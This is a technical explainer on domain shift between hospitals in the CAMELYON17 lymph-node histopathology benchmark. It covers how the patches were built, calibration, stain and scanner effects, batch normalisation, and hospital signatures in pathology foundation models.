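# Domain shift between hospitals in the CAMELYON17 benchmark and the reliability of uncertainty estimates under it

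## The CAMELYON17 slides and the tumour-patch task

CAMELYON17 is a public collection of 1,000 digitised microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at five medical centres in the Netherlands. A group at Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen assembled it for a 2017 competition in automated cancer detection. Machine-learning researchers often use a smaller version, CAMELYON17-WILDS, which consists of about 456,000 small square images, each labelled as tumour or no tumour and tagged with the hospital it came from. The hospital tags let researchers train a classifier on some of the hospitals and test it on another, where the staining, the scanner and the patients differ.

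Such a classifier gives a probability with each answer. A pathologist who wants to check only the doubtful answers has to rely on those probabilities, but they may be unreliable at a hospital that contributed no training data.

### From lymph node to digital slide

*1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018), the paper that describes the dataset, gives a five-year survival rate for breast cancer of 99% when the disease is localised, 85% when it has reached regional lymph nodes and 26% when it has reached distant organs. The cancer usually spreads first to the lymph nodes in the armpit. Surgeons inject a blue dye or a radioactive tracer near the tumour and remove the first node that the substance reaches, called the sentinel node. The pathologist's findings in that node help doctors decide whether the patient needs more nodes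 removed or radiotherapy to the armpit.

Technicians fix the node in formalin, embed it in paraffin wax, cut slices a few micrometres thick and mount them on glass. Unstained tissue is almost transparent, so they add two dyes. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin turns most of the surrounding material pink. Under this haematoxylin and eosin (H&E) stain, a healthy node looks like a dense field of small dark nuclei, and a metastasis (a colony of cancer cells that have travelled from the original tumour) appears as a patch of larger, less regular ones. The exact shades depend on the laboratory's staining recipe.

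Pathologists call a metastasis a macrometastasis if it is larger than 2 mm, a micrometastasis if it measures between 0.2 and 2 mm (or has more than 200 cells), and isolated tumour cells if it is smaller. Small metastases are easy to miss, so when an H&E slide shows no visible tumour, Dutch practice requires another slide with an antibody stain for cytokeratin, a protein that marks the cancer cells clearly.

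A slide scanner then photographs the glass at 0.23 to 0.25 micrometres per pixel. The resulting whole-slide image is roughly 100,000 by 200,000 pixels and typically about 4 GB, according to the report on the competition, *From Detection of Individual Metastases to Classification of Lymph Node Status* (Bándi, Geessink and colleagues, 2018). The file also holds a series of smaller copies, each half the width and height of the previous one. Ordinary image classifiers cannot process such a large image whole, so nearly all work on these slides begins by cutting them into patches.

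### The 2017 challenge

The competition was about patients. Entrants received 500 slides in 100 groups of five, each group with a stage that summarises how far the cancer had spread, and had to work out the stage for another 100 groups. There were five possible stages, from pN0 (no tumour found) through pN0(i+), pN1mi and pN1 to pN2. Bándi and colleagues scored the answers with a quadratic weighted kappa. Number the stages 1 to 5, and let $n_{ij}$ be the number of patients at true stage $i$ whom the algorithm put at stage $j$, with $r_i$ and $s_j$ the totals for each true and each predicted stage. Then

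$$\kappa_w = \frac{D_e - D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_o=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}(i-j)^2, \qquad D_e=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} r_i s_j (i-j)^2 .$$

$D_o$ is the algorithm's average penalty, and $D_e$ is the average penalty expected from chance agreement. An error of one stage has a penalty of 1, and an error of four stages has a penalty of 16. Perfect staging scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. The best entry before the deadline scored 0.89.

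The "patients" in CAMELYON17 are artificial. To get a similar spread of stages at every hospital, the organisers grouped five slides from five different people at the same hospital and treated them as one case. Each hospital supplied 200 slides, but the organisers list only 129 to 168 node operations per hospital, so some people must have supplied several slides. Those slides are in different artificial patients, so splitting the data by patient number can still put slides from the same person in both sets. Holding out a whole hospital avoids this problem.

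The organisers also oversampled positive slides, because most sentinel nodes contain no cancer and a random sample would have held few metastases. Roughly a third of the 500 training slides contain tumour.

All five hospitals appear in both the training and test halves of the competition data, so a high kappa does not show how well an algorithm would do at a sixth hospital. Concern about performance at new hospitals was part of the reason for including more of them. Litjens, Ciompi and van der Laak (2022), in *A Decade of GigaScience*, recall that they trained their first metastasis detector on 271 slides from one institution and realised it would do worse elsewhere because laboratories differ in how they fix, process, stain and scan tissue. By 2018 Litjens and colleagues were confident that algorithms trained on the five-centre collection would generalise well, and they noted that users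 could check this by leaving one centre out of training.

Only part of the collection can support a patch-level test, because a slide label records the largest metastasis on the slide but not its position. Trained observers outlined the metastases on 50 of the CAMELYON17 slides, ten per hospital, using the cytokeratin slides as a guide where they had them. The 399 slides of CAMELYON16, the 2016 predecessor, also have outlines but come from only two of the hospitals. Both collections are free to download without copyright restrictions through the AWS Registry of Open Data's *CAncer MEtastases in LYmph nOdes challeNge (CAMELYON) Dataset* page.

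### Which hospital is which

The released files identify hospitals by number, 0 to 4. Litjens and colleagues name the hospitals and their scanners but don't give the hospital numbers, and Siddique, Siddique and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence Field for Histopathology* that no authenticated list matches numbers to hospitals. Without one, it is easy to swap the two centres that each used a scanner no other centre used.

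Slide counts show fairly clearly which centre number belongs to which hospital. Litjens and colleagues count the training slides in each category for each named hospital. *Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition* (Ahmed and Namira, 2026) does the same for each centre number, using a corrected version of the data with eight fewer slides. Each count in the table below lists slides with no tumour, isolated tumour cells, micrometastases and macrometastases, in that order.

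| Centre | Hospital (inferred) | Scanner | Count by hospital name | Count by centre number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Canisius-Wilhelmina Hospital, Nijmegen | 3DHistech, 0.24 µm | 64 / 11 / 10 / 15 | 64 / 11 / 10 / 13 |
| 1 | Rijnstate Hospital, Arnhem | 3DHistech, 0.24 µm | 60 / 7 / 22 / 11 | 58 / 7 / 26 / 7 |
| 2 | University Medical Center Utrecht | Hamamatsu, 0.23 µm | 75 / 2 / 8 / 15 | 75 / 2 / 8 / 14 |
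| 3 | Radboud University Medical Center, Nijmegen | 3DHistech, 0.24 µm | 60 / 8 / 13 / 19 | 60 / 8 / 13 / 18 |
| 4 | LabPON, Hengelo | Philips, 0.25 µm | 64 / 7 / 4 / 25 | 61 / 8 / 5 / 24 |

This assignment is an inference, but the pattern makes any other unlikely. Utrecht is the only hospital with just two slides of isolated tumour cells, and LabPON has by far the fewest micrometastases. This makes centre 2 the Hamamatsu site and centre 4 the Philips site. The three 3DHistech rows cover slides from Arnhem and both Nijmegen hospitals, which staff at Radboud scanned on site with the same model of scanner.

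### Building CAMELYON17-WILDS

WILDS is a set of ten benchmarks for studying what happens when training and test data differ in realistic ways. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built its tumour task from the 50 outlined slides.

1. They took the third-highest resolution level of each slide, which shrinks the scan by a factor of four along each side. One pixel then covers 0.92 to 1.0 micrometres of tissue.
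2. They cut the slide into patches of 96×96 pixels, moving 32 pixels at a time. Neighbouring patches overlap by two thirds, but their central 32×32 squares do not overlap at all.
3. They labelled a patch as tumour if its central square contains at least one pixel inside a pathologist's outline.
4. They labelled a patch as normal if it has no tumour and if tissue fills at least 20% of the central square. To tell tissue from bare glass they used Otsu's method, which picks the brightness cut-off that best separates an image's pixels into two groups. Patches with neither tumour nor enough tissue went out.
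5. They kept nearly all the tumour patches and drew normal patches at random until each hospital, in each split, had equal numbers of both.

A patch is a little under 100 micrometres wide. Its label depends only on a square within it about 30 micrometres wide, enough for a few cells side by side, and the rest of the patch provides context.

The rule for normal patches is ambiguous at the edge of a tumour. Siddique and colleagues read it as allowing tumour outside the patch's central square. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026), which builds its own patches, discards those with tumour only outside the central square, "as in WILDS". Koh and colleagues define the label by the central square alone, which favours Siddique and colleagues' reading. On that reading, some normal patches are mostly tumour, and a classifier has to learn to label each patch by its central square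 alone.

The splits follow the hospitals. The centre numbers come from Siddique and colleagues, and the hospital names rest on the matching above.

| Split | Patches | Slides | Centres and scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 302,436 | 30 | 0 and 3 (3DHistech), 4 (Philips) |
| In-distribution validation | 33,560 | the same 30 | 0 and 3 (3DHistech), 4 (Philips) |
| Out-of-distribution validation | 34,904 | 10 | 1 (3DHistech) |
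| Test | 85,054 | 10 | 2 (Hamamatsu) |

"In-distribution" means from the training hospitals, and "out-of-distribution" means from a hospital absent from training. Koh and colleagues chose Utrecht as the test hospital because its patches looked the most different from the rest, so it is a deliberately hard case rather than a random choice among Dutch hospitals. The scanners also make the two held-out hospitals unequal tests. The slides from Arnhem went through the same type of scanner as those from two of the three training hospitals, so the main difference there is how the laboratory prepared the tissue. Utrecht adds a scanner that produced none of the training patches. The magnification also differs slightly. Koh and colleagues shrank every scan by the same factor, so a cell from Utrecht should look about 4% wider than the same cell on the 3DHistech scanner and about 9% wider than on the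 Philips. Their baseline network correctly classified 93% of the in-distribution patches, 85% of those from Arnhem and 70% of those from Utrecht.

The patches are numerous but far from independent. All 85,054 test patches come from ten slides, neighbours share most of their pixels, and slides with large tumours supply more patches than the others. To account for this, Siddique and colleagues resampled whole patients from Arnhem (there are eight patient numbers) rather than single patches. The 95% interval for one network's ranking score then ran from 0.39 to 0.87, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

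The in-distribution validation set has a different weakness. Its patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so many of them overlap with tissue the network was trained on. Accuracy on this set, like any measure of the quality of the predicted probabilities, is therefore optimistic even for new patients at the training hospitals. Koh and colleagues left out an in-distribution test set for a related reason, which is that in practice nobody has labels for only a random sample of a slide's patches.

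Other patch collections have similar names and a different make-up. PCam, for instance, comes from CAMELYON16 and covers two hospitals.

### Domain shift, confidence and calibration

A domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Koh and colleagues write $P_d$ for the distribution of patches and labels at hospital $d$. The training data are then a mixture of $P_0$, $P_3$ and $P_4$, and the test data come from $P_2$. Fixation, dye, scanner and patients differ between hospitals, though the tumour biology may be much the same. A network trained on three hospitals can learn which image features come from the disease and which from the laboratory only where those three hospitals differ.

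Take a single patch from Utrecht, and suppose a trained network gives it a probability of 0.92 for tumour and 0.08 for normal. The network's prediction is tumour. Its confidence is the probability of the predicted class, 0.92. (With two classes, confidence can never fall below 0.5.) Suppose the pathologist's outline does cross the central square, so that the prediction is correct. Was 0.92 the right number? One patch cannot settle that. The number makes a claim about a group: of all the patches on which the network has a confidence near 0.92, about 92 in every 100 should turn out to be correct. A network is calibrated if this holds at every level of confidence,

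$$P(\text{prediction correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c .$$

If the network classifies only 70 in 100 of those patches correctly, it is overconfident. A domain shift can cause this without any outward sign, because the network still outputs confidences like 0.92 whether or not they match its accuracy.

Calibration is separate from the ability to distinguish tumour from normal tissue. That ability is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen tumour patch gets a higher tumour probability than a randomly chosen normal patch. AUROC therefore depends only on how the patches are ranked. Suppose a network gives every normal patch 0.10 and every tumour patch 0.90 at its training hospitals, but a darker stain at a new hospital raises these outputs to 0.60 and 0.99. The ranking is still perfect and the AUROC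 is still 1, but every output is now above 0.5, so the network classifies every patch as tumour and is wrong on half of a balanced test set. Conversely, a program that outputs 0.5 for every patch is perfectly calibrated on balanced data but cannot rank the patches.

Real classifiers show milder versions of the same thing. Siddique and colleagues compared a standard convolutional network with a small classifier of their own on patches from the training hospitals, split by patient number. The two ranked patches about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.978 and 0.973, but at the usual cut-off of 0.5 the convolutional network missed 34% of the tumour patches and the other missed under 16%. That set had only three patient numbers, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the gap shows that a shift in the probabilities can greatly change the number of missed tumour patches even when the ranking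 hardly changes. The effect can be very large across hospitals. In tests on whole slides, Ahmed and Namira found that a classifier with a pooled AUROC of 0.94 correctly cleared between 29% and 98% of the tumour-free slides, depending on which hospital they had held out.

The correct tumour probability for a patch also depends on how common tumour is in the data. In CAMELYON17-WILDS, half the patches contain tumour by design, a much higher share than in a scan of a whole node. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on these balanced patches and gives a patch a tumour probability of 0.9. By Bayes' rule, patches with this score are nine times as common among tumour patches as among normal ones. If only one patch in a hundred contains tumour, the odds become $9 \times \tfrac{1}{99}$, and the correct probability is about 8%. Without such a correction, good calibration on this benchmark does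 not carry over to routine slides.

### Errors in the labels

All of these measurements treat the outlines as ground truth, but the outlines are incomplete. The CAMELYON17 organisers warn on the page *Downloading the data set* that the observers outlined all macrometastases and micrometastases but not all isolated tumour cells. A patch centred on an unmarked cluster of these cells may therefore be labelled "normal", and a network that correctly gives it a tumour probability of 0.99 is then counted as confidently wrong. Such label errors matter most at high confidence, where few mistakes are expected. Among 100 patches with a confidence of 0.99, there should be one mistake, and a single wrong label doubles that.

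*Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer* (Ling, Lei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined all 1,399 slides of CAMELYON16 and CAMELYON17 and published the result as CAMELYON+. The team removed 49 slides, 26 because the tissue showed the effects of earlier treatment (dead or scarred areas where tumour had been) and most of the others because of blur, poor staining or poor quality. They corrected labels and outlines on the remaining 1,350 and drew new outlines on positive slides that had none, including slides from the competition's test half.

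Ahmed and Namira report only three whole-slide labels that differ from the official ones among the 492 CAMELYON17 training slides still in the release. All three changed from macrometastasis to micrometastasis. The outlines still have more problems. They could not use the outlines of 18 of the 174 positive slides, mostly because no outline file existed, and 7 of those 18 were among the 36 slides with isolated tumour cells.

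CAMELYON17-WILDS predates these corrections. Koh and colleagues cut its patches using the original outlines, so errors in those outlines still affect results on the benchmark unless someone cuts the patches again using the CAMELYON+ outlines.

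## How far accuracy falls at a new hospital, and why

In 2021, the WILDS baseline was 23 percentage points less accurate at Utrecht than at its training hospitals. Classifiers in 2026 score from 55% to 97% on the same patches, and the reasons for this spread help explain where the errors come from.

### The 2021 baselines

Koh and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with 121 layers, from scratch on the patches. Ordinary training, which machine-learning papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), makes the average loss over all training patches as small as possible and ignores the hospital tags. They also tried three methods that use the tags:

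- CORAL adds a penalty when the network's last-layer features have different means or covariances at different hospitals.
- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds a penalty when the best linear classifier on those features differs from one hospital to another.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss at the training hospital where it is highest.

The table gives mean accuracy in percent over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

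| Tested at | ERM | Group DRO | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 93.2 (5.2) | 93.7 (5.2) | 95.4 (3.6) | 91.6 (7.7) |
| Arnhem (validation) | 84.9 (3.1) | 85.5 (2.2) | 86.2 (1.4) | 86.2 (1.4) |
| Utrecht (test) | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | 59.5 (7.7) | 64.2 (8.1) |

With ten runs, the standard error of each Utrecht mean is 2 to 3 points, so Group DRO and ordinary training perform about equally well there. CORAL did slightly better than ordinary training everywhere else, but its deficit of 11 points at Utrecht is too large to be noise. A likely reason is that CORAL's penalty can only reduce differences among the three training hospitals, so it does nothing about any other way Utrecht may differ from them. The tuning results fit this explanation. Koh and colleagues tried several penalty strengths for CORAL and IRM, and the weakest gave the best accuracy at Arnhem for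 both methods.

### Adding one slide from Utrecht

The accuracies of 93.2% and 70.3% were measured on different sets of patches, so the fall could have occurred because Utrecht's tumours are harder to recognise, whatever data a network is trained on. To check this, Koh and colleagues moved one of the ten Utrecht slides, chosen at random, into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

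So a good part of the loss comes from the absence of Utrecht examples in training, and adding even a small number of them helps a lot. The added slide held roughly 5,100 patches, about 6% of the test set and under 2% of the enlarged training set. It held at most about an eighth of Utrecht's tumour patches, so the network must have improved mainly on tumour from other slides. That suggests it learned something the Utrecht slides have in common.

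The experiment does not show whether that common property is the stain, the scanner or something else. It also used only one slide. The ten runs varied the random seed, and accuracy still had a standard deviation of 9.8 points between them. Koh and colleagues expected more Utrecht data to raise accuracy above 82.9%.

In *General lightweight framework for vision foundation model*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained with data from all five hospitals. Each hospital trained its own small network with help from a shared model, and accuracy ranged from 97.1% to 99.1% across the hospitals. The paper labels them A to E, but the sizes of their test sets identify them. Centre C is Utrecht, because its 17,011 test patches are a fifth of Utrecht's 85,054, to the nearest patch. Utrecht had the highest accuracy here, although it was the hardest hospital in WILDS.

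That number is probably inflated. The sizes of the test sets at the other hospitals are also consistent with a fifth of the WILDS patches, which is what a random split by patch would produce. Under such a split, many test patches share pixels with training patches from the same slide. The result is therefore weak evidence about new patients at Utrecht, though it is good evidence that a model can learn to classify the Utrecht patches.

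### Accuracy at Utrecht in 2026

*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) retrained DenseNet-121 with nearly the same settings that Koh and colleagues used in 2021. Its accuracy was 96.6% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 78.7% at Arnhem and 67.3% at Utrecht. The Arnhem figure is lower than in 2021 partly because Koh and colleagues stopped training when accuracy at Arnhem peaked, whereas the 2026 run used only the training hospitals to decide which version of the network to keep.

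In *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) reached a much higher accuracy, 97.3% at Utrecht on the official split. They used a pathology foundation model called Phikon, a large network pretrained on about 40 million tissue images, to turn each patch into a list of numbers (its features). They then trained separate classifiers to tell tumour from normal tissue using those features. The best was a Gaussian process, which classifies a patch by its similarity to training patches. They compared two ways of fitting one, a slower method that draws samples and a faster variational approximation, and also tested three neural networks.

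| Classifier | Input | Accuracy | Tumour patches missed | Normal patches called tumour | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, sampled | Phikon features | 97.3% | 3.1% | 2.3% | 0.992 |
| Gaussian process, variational | Phikon features | 84.8% | 30.4% | about 0% | 0.994 |
| Small neural network | Phikon features | 81.1% | 37.7% | about 0% | 0.956 |
| U-Net (convolutional) | Pixels | 81.7% | 21.7% | 15% | 0.893 |
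| Vision transformer | Pixels | 54.8% | 79.8% | 11% | 0.651 |

The column for normal patches is calculated from the accuracy and the share of tumour patches missed, which is possible because half the patches contain tumour.

The variational Gaussian process ranks the Utrecht patches marginally better than the sampled one, but its accuracy is 12.5 points lower, and practically all of its errors are missed tumour. Its tumour patches generally score higher than its normal patches, but many score below 0.5 and are therefore classified as normal. The small neural network has the same problem. Both classifiers have low accuracy at Utrecht mostly because their probabilities have shifted towards "normal", and much less because they fail to distinguish tumour from normal tissue.

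Utrecht may not fully explain the drop in accuracy, since the same small network also missed 23% of the tumour patches in PCam. Zheng and colleagues ran each neural network only once. They also note that their results are not a standard leaderboard entry, because Phikon uses outside training data. Still, Phikon's features alone clearly don't guarantee good accuracy at Utrecht, since accuracy was 97% with one classifier on top and 81% with another.

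### Stain

A dye absorbs a fixed fraction of the light for each unit of dye in the way, so brightness falls exponentially as the amount of dye grows. Let $I_{0,c}$ be the brightness of blank glass in colour channel $c$ (red, green or blue), and let $h$ and $e$ be the amounts of haematoxylin and eosin at a pixel. Then

$$I_c = I_{0,c}\,10^{-(a_{c,H}h + a_{c,E}e)}, \qquad \mathrm{OD}_c = -\log_{10}\frac{I_c}{I_{0,c}} = a_{c,H}\,h + a_{c,E}\,e .$$

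The constants $a_{c,H}$ and $a_{c,E}$ describe how strongly each dye absorbs in that channel. Unlike brightness, the optical density $\mathrm{OD}_c$ is proportional to the amount of dye, and the contributions of the two dyes add up. The three channels give three equations for two unknowns, so given the constants, software can work out $h$ and $e$ at every pixel.

Suppose blank glass has a brightness of 240. A nucleus with an optical density of 0.30 then has a brightness of 120, and a pale area with an optical density of 0.05 has a brightness of 214. If a second laboratory leaves 30% more dye in the tissue, the optical densities rise to 0.39 and 0.065, and the brightnesses fall to 98 and 207. The nucleus has darkened by 22 units and the pale area by 7, so adding the same amount to every brightness can't undo the change. Dividing every optical density by 1.3 undoes it exactly. A thicker slice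 of tissue has much the same effect as more dye, because the light passes through more stained tissue.

Colour augmentation uses this model during training. For each patch, the software computes $h$ and $e$ and replaces $h$ with $\alpha h + \beta$, where $\alpha$ is a random number near 1 and $\beta$ is a random number near 0. It does the same for $e$ with new random numbers, then converts the result back to colours, keeping the patch's label the same. The network thus learns to classify the same tissue at many dye strengths. This requires no data from the new hospital, but it only helps if the random range is wide enough to include that hospital's stain.

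Stain normalisation changes the images instead. It estimates each slide's absorption constants from the slide's own pixels, solves for $h$ and $e$, rescales them to match a reference slide and redraws the image with the reference slide's constants. A new hospital's patches then look more like the training patches. However, the estimates can be affected by the tissue as well as the staining. A slide full of tumour has more nuclei, and therefore more haematoxylin, than one full of fat, and normalisation may remove some of that difference along with the differences between laboratories.

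Tellez and colleagues (2019) provide the main evidence that stain matters most here. They trained models on one hospital's data and tested them on the others', using patches from the same CAMELYON17 slides. Koh and colleagues cite that work as finding that staining differences were the main source of variation between the hospitals and that stain augmentation could close the accuracy gap.

Koh and colleagues excluded colour augmentation from their baselines and from one of the two leaderboard tracks so that they could compare general-purpose methods. The 70.3% accuracy therefore comes from a network trained without colour augmentation, the standard remedy. A pathology group that trains with strong colour augmentation should expect a smaller fall in accuracy.

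### Scanner

Each colour value from a scanner adds up light over a band of wavelengths, rather than measuring absorption at just one. The lamp's spectrum and the sensor's sensitivity determine how much each wavelength counts, and the manufacturer's software then adjusts the colours. The constants $a_{c,H}$ and $a_{c,E}$ therefore depend on the scanner as well as the dye, and the same slide gives different colours on two scanners. Stain augmentation covers some of this variation too, because it changes the colours regardless of whether the stain or the scanner made them differ. So when augmentation closes a gap, both stain and scanner may have contributed to that gap. Scanners also differ in sharpness and magnification, which colour methods don't correct.

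Arnhem's slides went through the same type of scanner as those of two training hospitals, which gives a rough way to separate the scanner's effect from that of other differences between hospitals. In the 2026 retraining of DenseNet-121, accuracy fell by 18 points at Arnhem and by 29 at Utrecht, so a large fall is evidently possible without a new type of scanner. The 11-point difference can't be attributed to the scanner alone, because Utrecht also has its own laboratory and patients. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization (2026)* describes a split that trains on the three 3DHistech hospitals and tests on the other two, so that every test slide comes from an unfamiliar scanner. This split doesn't isolate the scanner's effect either, because the laboratory also changes.

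Only an experiment that varies one factor at a time can separate the causes of the drop in accuracy. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. The foundation models held up well, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining. This fits with how much a single Utrecht slide helped DenseNet-121.

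### Patients and lesions

WILDS fixes the share of tumour patches at half for every hospital, so differences in that share cannot explain the fall in accuracy. The kind of tumour can still differ, because hospitals see different patients and different subtypes of breast cancer.

Each hospital has only ten slides, so the measured drop in accuracy depends heavily on chance. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of pathology foundation models, reports that most tumour patches at each hospital come from two or three slides. Splitting each hospital's data by slide produced sets with anywhere from 0.1% to 83% tumour patches. At one hospital, the share was 5.8% in the training set and 81% in the test set. If the metastases on the two or three slides that supply most of Utrecht's tumour patches happened to have an unusual growth pattern, it would appear in the benchmark as a hospital effect.

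The experiment with the extra slide is evidence against this being the main cause, because one slide with a modest share of the tumour improved accuracy on the rest. A smaller contribution is still possible, but ten slides are too few to measure it well.

### Batch normalisation

Differences in stain and scanner change the pixels, but a pathologist can usually read the slides despite this. One type of layer explains much of why DenseNet-121 responds so badly to the same differences.

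Inside a convolutional network, each layer produces many channels, each a map of how strongly some pattern appears in the patch. Batch normalisation keeps the values in each channel in a steady range. During training, it takes the current batch of patches (32 in the WILDS baseline), computes the channel's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and replaces each value $x$ with

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},$$

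followed by a learned scaling and shift. It also keeps a running average of the means and variances. When training is over, the layer stops looking at batches and uses the stored averages for every patch it receives.

For example, a channel might have a stored mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At the training hospitals, its average value becomes $(0.6-0.6)/0.1 = 0$. If a darker stain at a new hospital raises the channel's mean to 0.75, the layer still subtracts 0.6, so the average becomes $(0.75-0.6)/0.1 = 1.5$. Networks usually set negative values to zero at the next step. If the values follow a bell curve and the learned scaling and shift leave them unchanged, half of them stay above zero at the training hospitals and 93% at the new one, so a signal that used to separate two kinds of tissue is now on nearly all the time. DenseNet-121 has more than a hundred of these layers, and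 each passes its distorted output on to the next.

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) tested this on CAMELYON17-WILDS in *Beyond Deep Ensembles* by making the layers use the mean and standard deviation of the current test batch instead of the stored ones. In the example, the layer would then subtract 0.75 and the average would return to 0. In their test, the gap between the training hospitals and Utrecht disappeared, and so did the large differences between runs. They present the result as a plot rather than a table, and they name the network as ResNet-20 in one place and DenseNet-121 in another. Both networks normally contain batch normalisation, so the explanation holds for either.

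This finding is compatible with the evidence on stain. A change of stain shifts the channel means away from the stored statistics, and this mismatch causes errors. Training on more varied colours or updating the statistics can fix the problem.

Training can also compensate for a mismatch in the stored statistics. The extra Utrecht slide made up less than 2% of the training patches, so in the example it would have moved the stored mean only from 0.6 to about 0.603. Accuracy still rose by 12 points. The stored statistics were almost as wrong for Utrecht as before, but the network had now trained on labeled patches with the same mismatch.

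Seligmann and colleagues concluded that CAMELYON17 is less interesting for comparing methods under domain shift, and they left it out of their main evaluation. This was sensible because they wanted to compare Bayesian methods, and one setting in the normalisation layers had a larger effect than the methods were likely to have. But using stored statistics in those layers is the default in standard software, so a hospital that installs such a network in the usual way also gets the fault. The problem is real, though more specific than a general failure of networks to generalise to new hospitals.

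A published method that beats the DenseNet-121 baseline by ten points may therefore only be compensating for the stored batch-normalisation statistics. Rerunning the baseline with batch statistics, or testing the method on a network without batch normalisation, would help show whether this is the case.

Batch statistics also look better on this benchmark than they would in a clinic. Suppose that at the new hospital the channel averages 0.7 on normal patches and 0.8 on tumour patches. In a balanced batch the mean is 0.75, so with a standard deviation of 0.1 normal patches land at −0.5 and tumour patches at +0.5. In a batch with 1% tumour the mean is 0.701, and normal patches land at about 0 and tumour patches at about +1. The same normal tissue now gets a higher value because there is less tumour around it. Randomly mixed batches from CAMELYON17-WILDS are close to balanced, so a test on them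 rarely meets this problem. (A later section covers better ways to adapt a model to a new hospital.)

Removing batch normalisation doesn't fully solve the problem. Phikon is a vision transformer, which normally normalises each patch separately, and Zheng and colleagues describe no normalisation layers in the small neural network they put on top of it. This combination still missed 38% of the tumour patches at Utrecht.

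### Hospital signatures in foundation models

A model pretrained on millions of images from many hospitals can still be sensitive to the differences between them. Pretraining uses only the images, without diagnoses, and rewards the model for capturing whatever distinguishes one image from another, including the stain and the scanner.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured the result for ten foundation models. They took 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centres in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection, and looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch in a model's feature space. Their robustness index is

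$$R_{50} = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same centre}},$$

with both counts taken over all patches. If 40 of the 50 neighbours share a patch's cancer type and 48 share its centre, the index is 0.83. A value below 1 means that patches group more by centre than by disease. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon scored 0.84 and its successor Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple linear classifier on Phikon's features named the correct centre for 98.7% of patches and the correct cancer type for 83%.

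The grouping also affected diagnoses. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by its nearest neighbours and then examined the errors. If the centre had no influence, about a fifth of the neighbours responsible for an error would have come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest of these neighbours did.

Much of the same team then built PathoROB, a larger benchmark with 28 tissue classes from 34 centres, including slides from CAMELYON. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) used it to test 20 foundation models and found robustness deficits in all of them. According to a figure from the study, reproduced in HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, a linear classifier could identify the centre of most patches from each model's features. Virchow2's features separated patches mainly by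 whether they showed normal tissue or tumour, and secondarily by centre.

Larger pretraining sets help somewhat. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of pretraining data and robustness in the PathoROB results. It adds that combining stain normalisation with a correction of the features did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres. Robustness rankings seem fairly stable. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) applied a different measure to 20 models and got similar rankings on three benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.90. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) tries to remove the signature by further training ten models, including Phikon and Virchow2.

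Zheng and colleagues obtained 97.3% at Utrecht from Phikon, even though the model has a strong hospital signature. This is possible because features can hold information about both the hospital and the tumour, and the signature does harm only if the classifier responds to it. Two things can make it respond, the first of which is a correlation between hospital and label in the training data. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a case from the PathoROB study in which a model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy samples. CAMELYON17-WILDS cannot reproduce this fault, because its classes are balanced at every hospital and the signature therefore doesn't help predict the label. Routine archives are rarely so balanced, so a classifier trained on one may learn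 a shortcut that it would not learn from this benchmark.

The other reason is that Utrecht's signature lies outside the range of the three training hospitals, and nothing in training determines how a classifier should respond to it. Two classifiers that agree on nearly every patch from the training hospitals can therefore respond differently to the Utrecht signature. One can keep its tumour probabilities where they should be while the other gives a third of the tumour patches a probability below 0.5.

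## Splitting the hospitals and choosing a model

Before measuring uncertainty, an evaluator has to decide which hospitals to hold out and which trained network to test. On CAMELYON17-WILDS, either decision can change accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, so these decisions also affect whether a model looks well calibrated.

### What each split measures

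The official split uses three hospitals for training, Arnhem for choosing the model and Utrecht for testing. It is the split to use when comparing results with published ones, but other splits are useful for studying other questions.

| Split | Train on | Test on | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Centres 0, 3 and 4 | Utrecht | How does a method compare with others at one deliberately hard hospital? |
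| Leave one hospital out | The remaining hospitals | Each hospital in turn | How much do results vary between hospitals? |
| Single source | One hospital | The other four | How well does a model built at one site work elsewhere? |
| By scanner | The three 3DHistech hospitals | Utrecht and LabPON | What happens when both the scanner and the laboratory are new? |
| Pooled | Any | Several held-out hospitals, merged | How accurate is the model on an average patch from those hospitals? |

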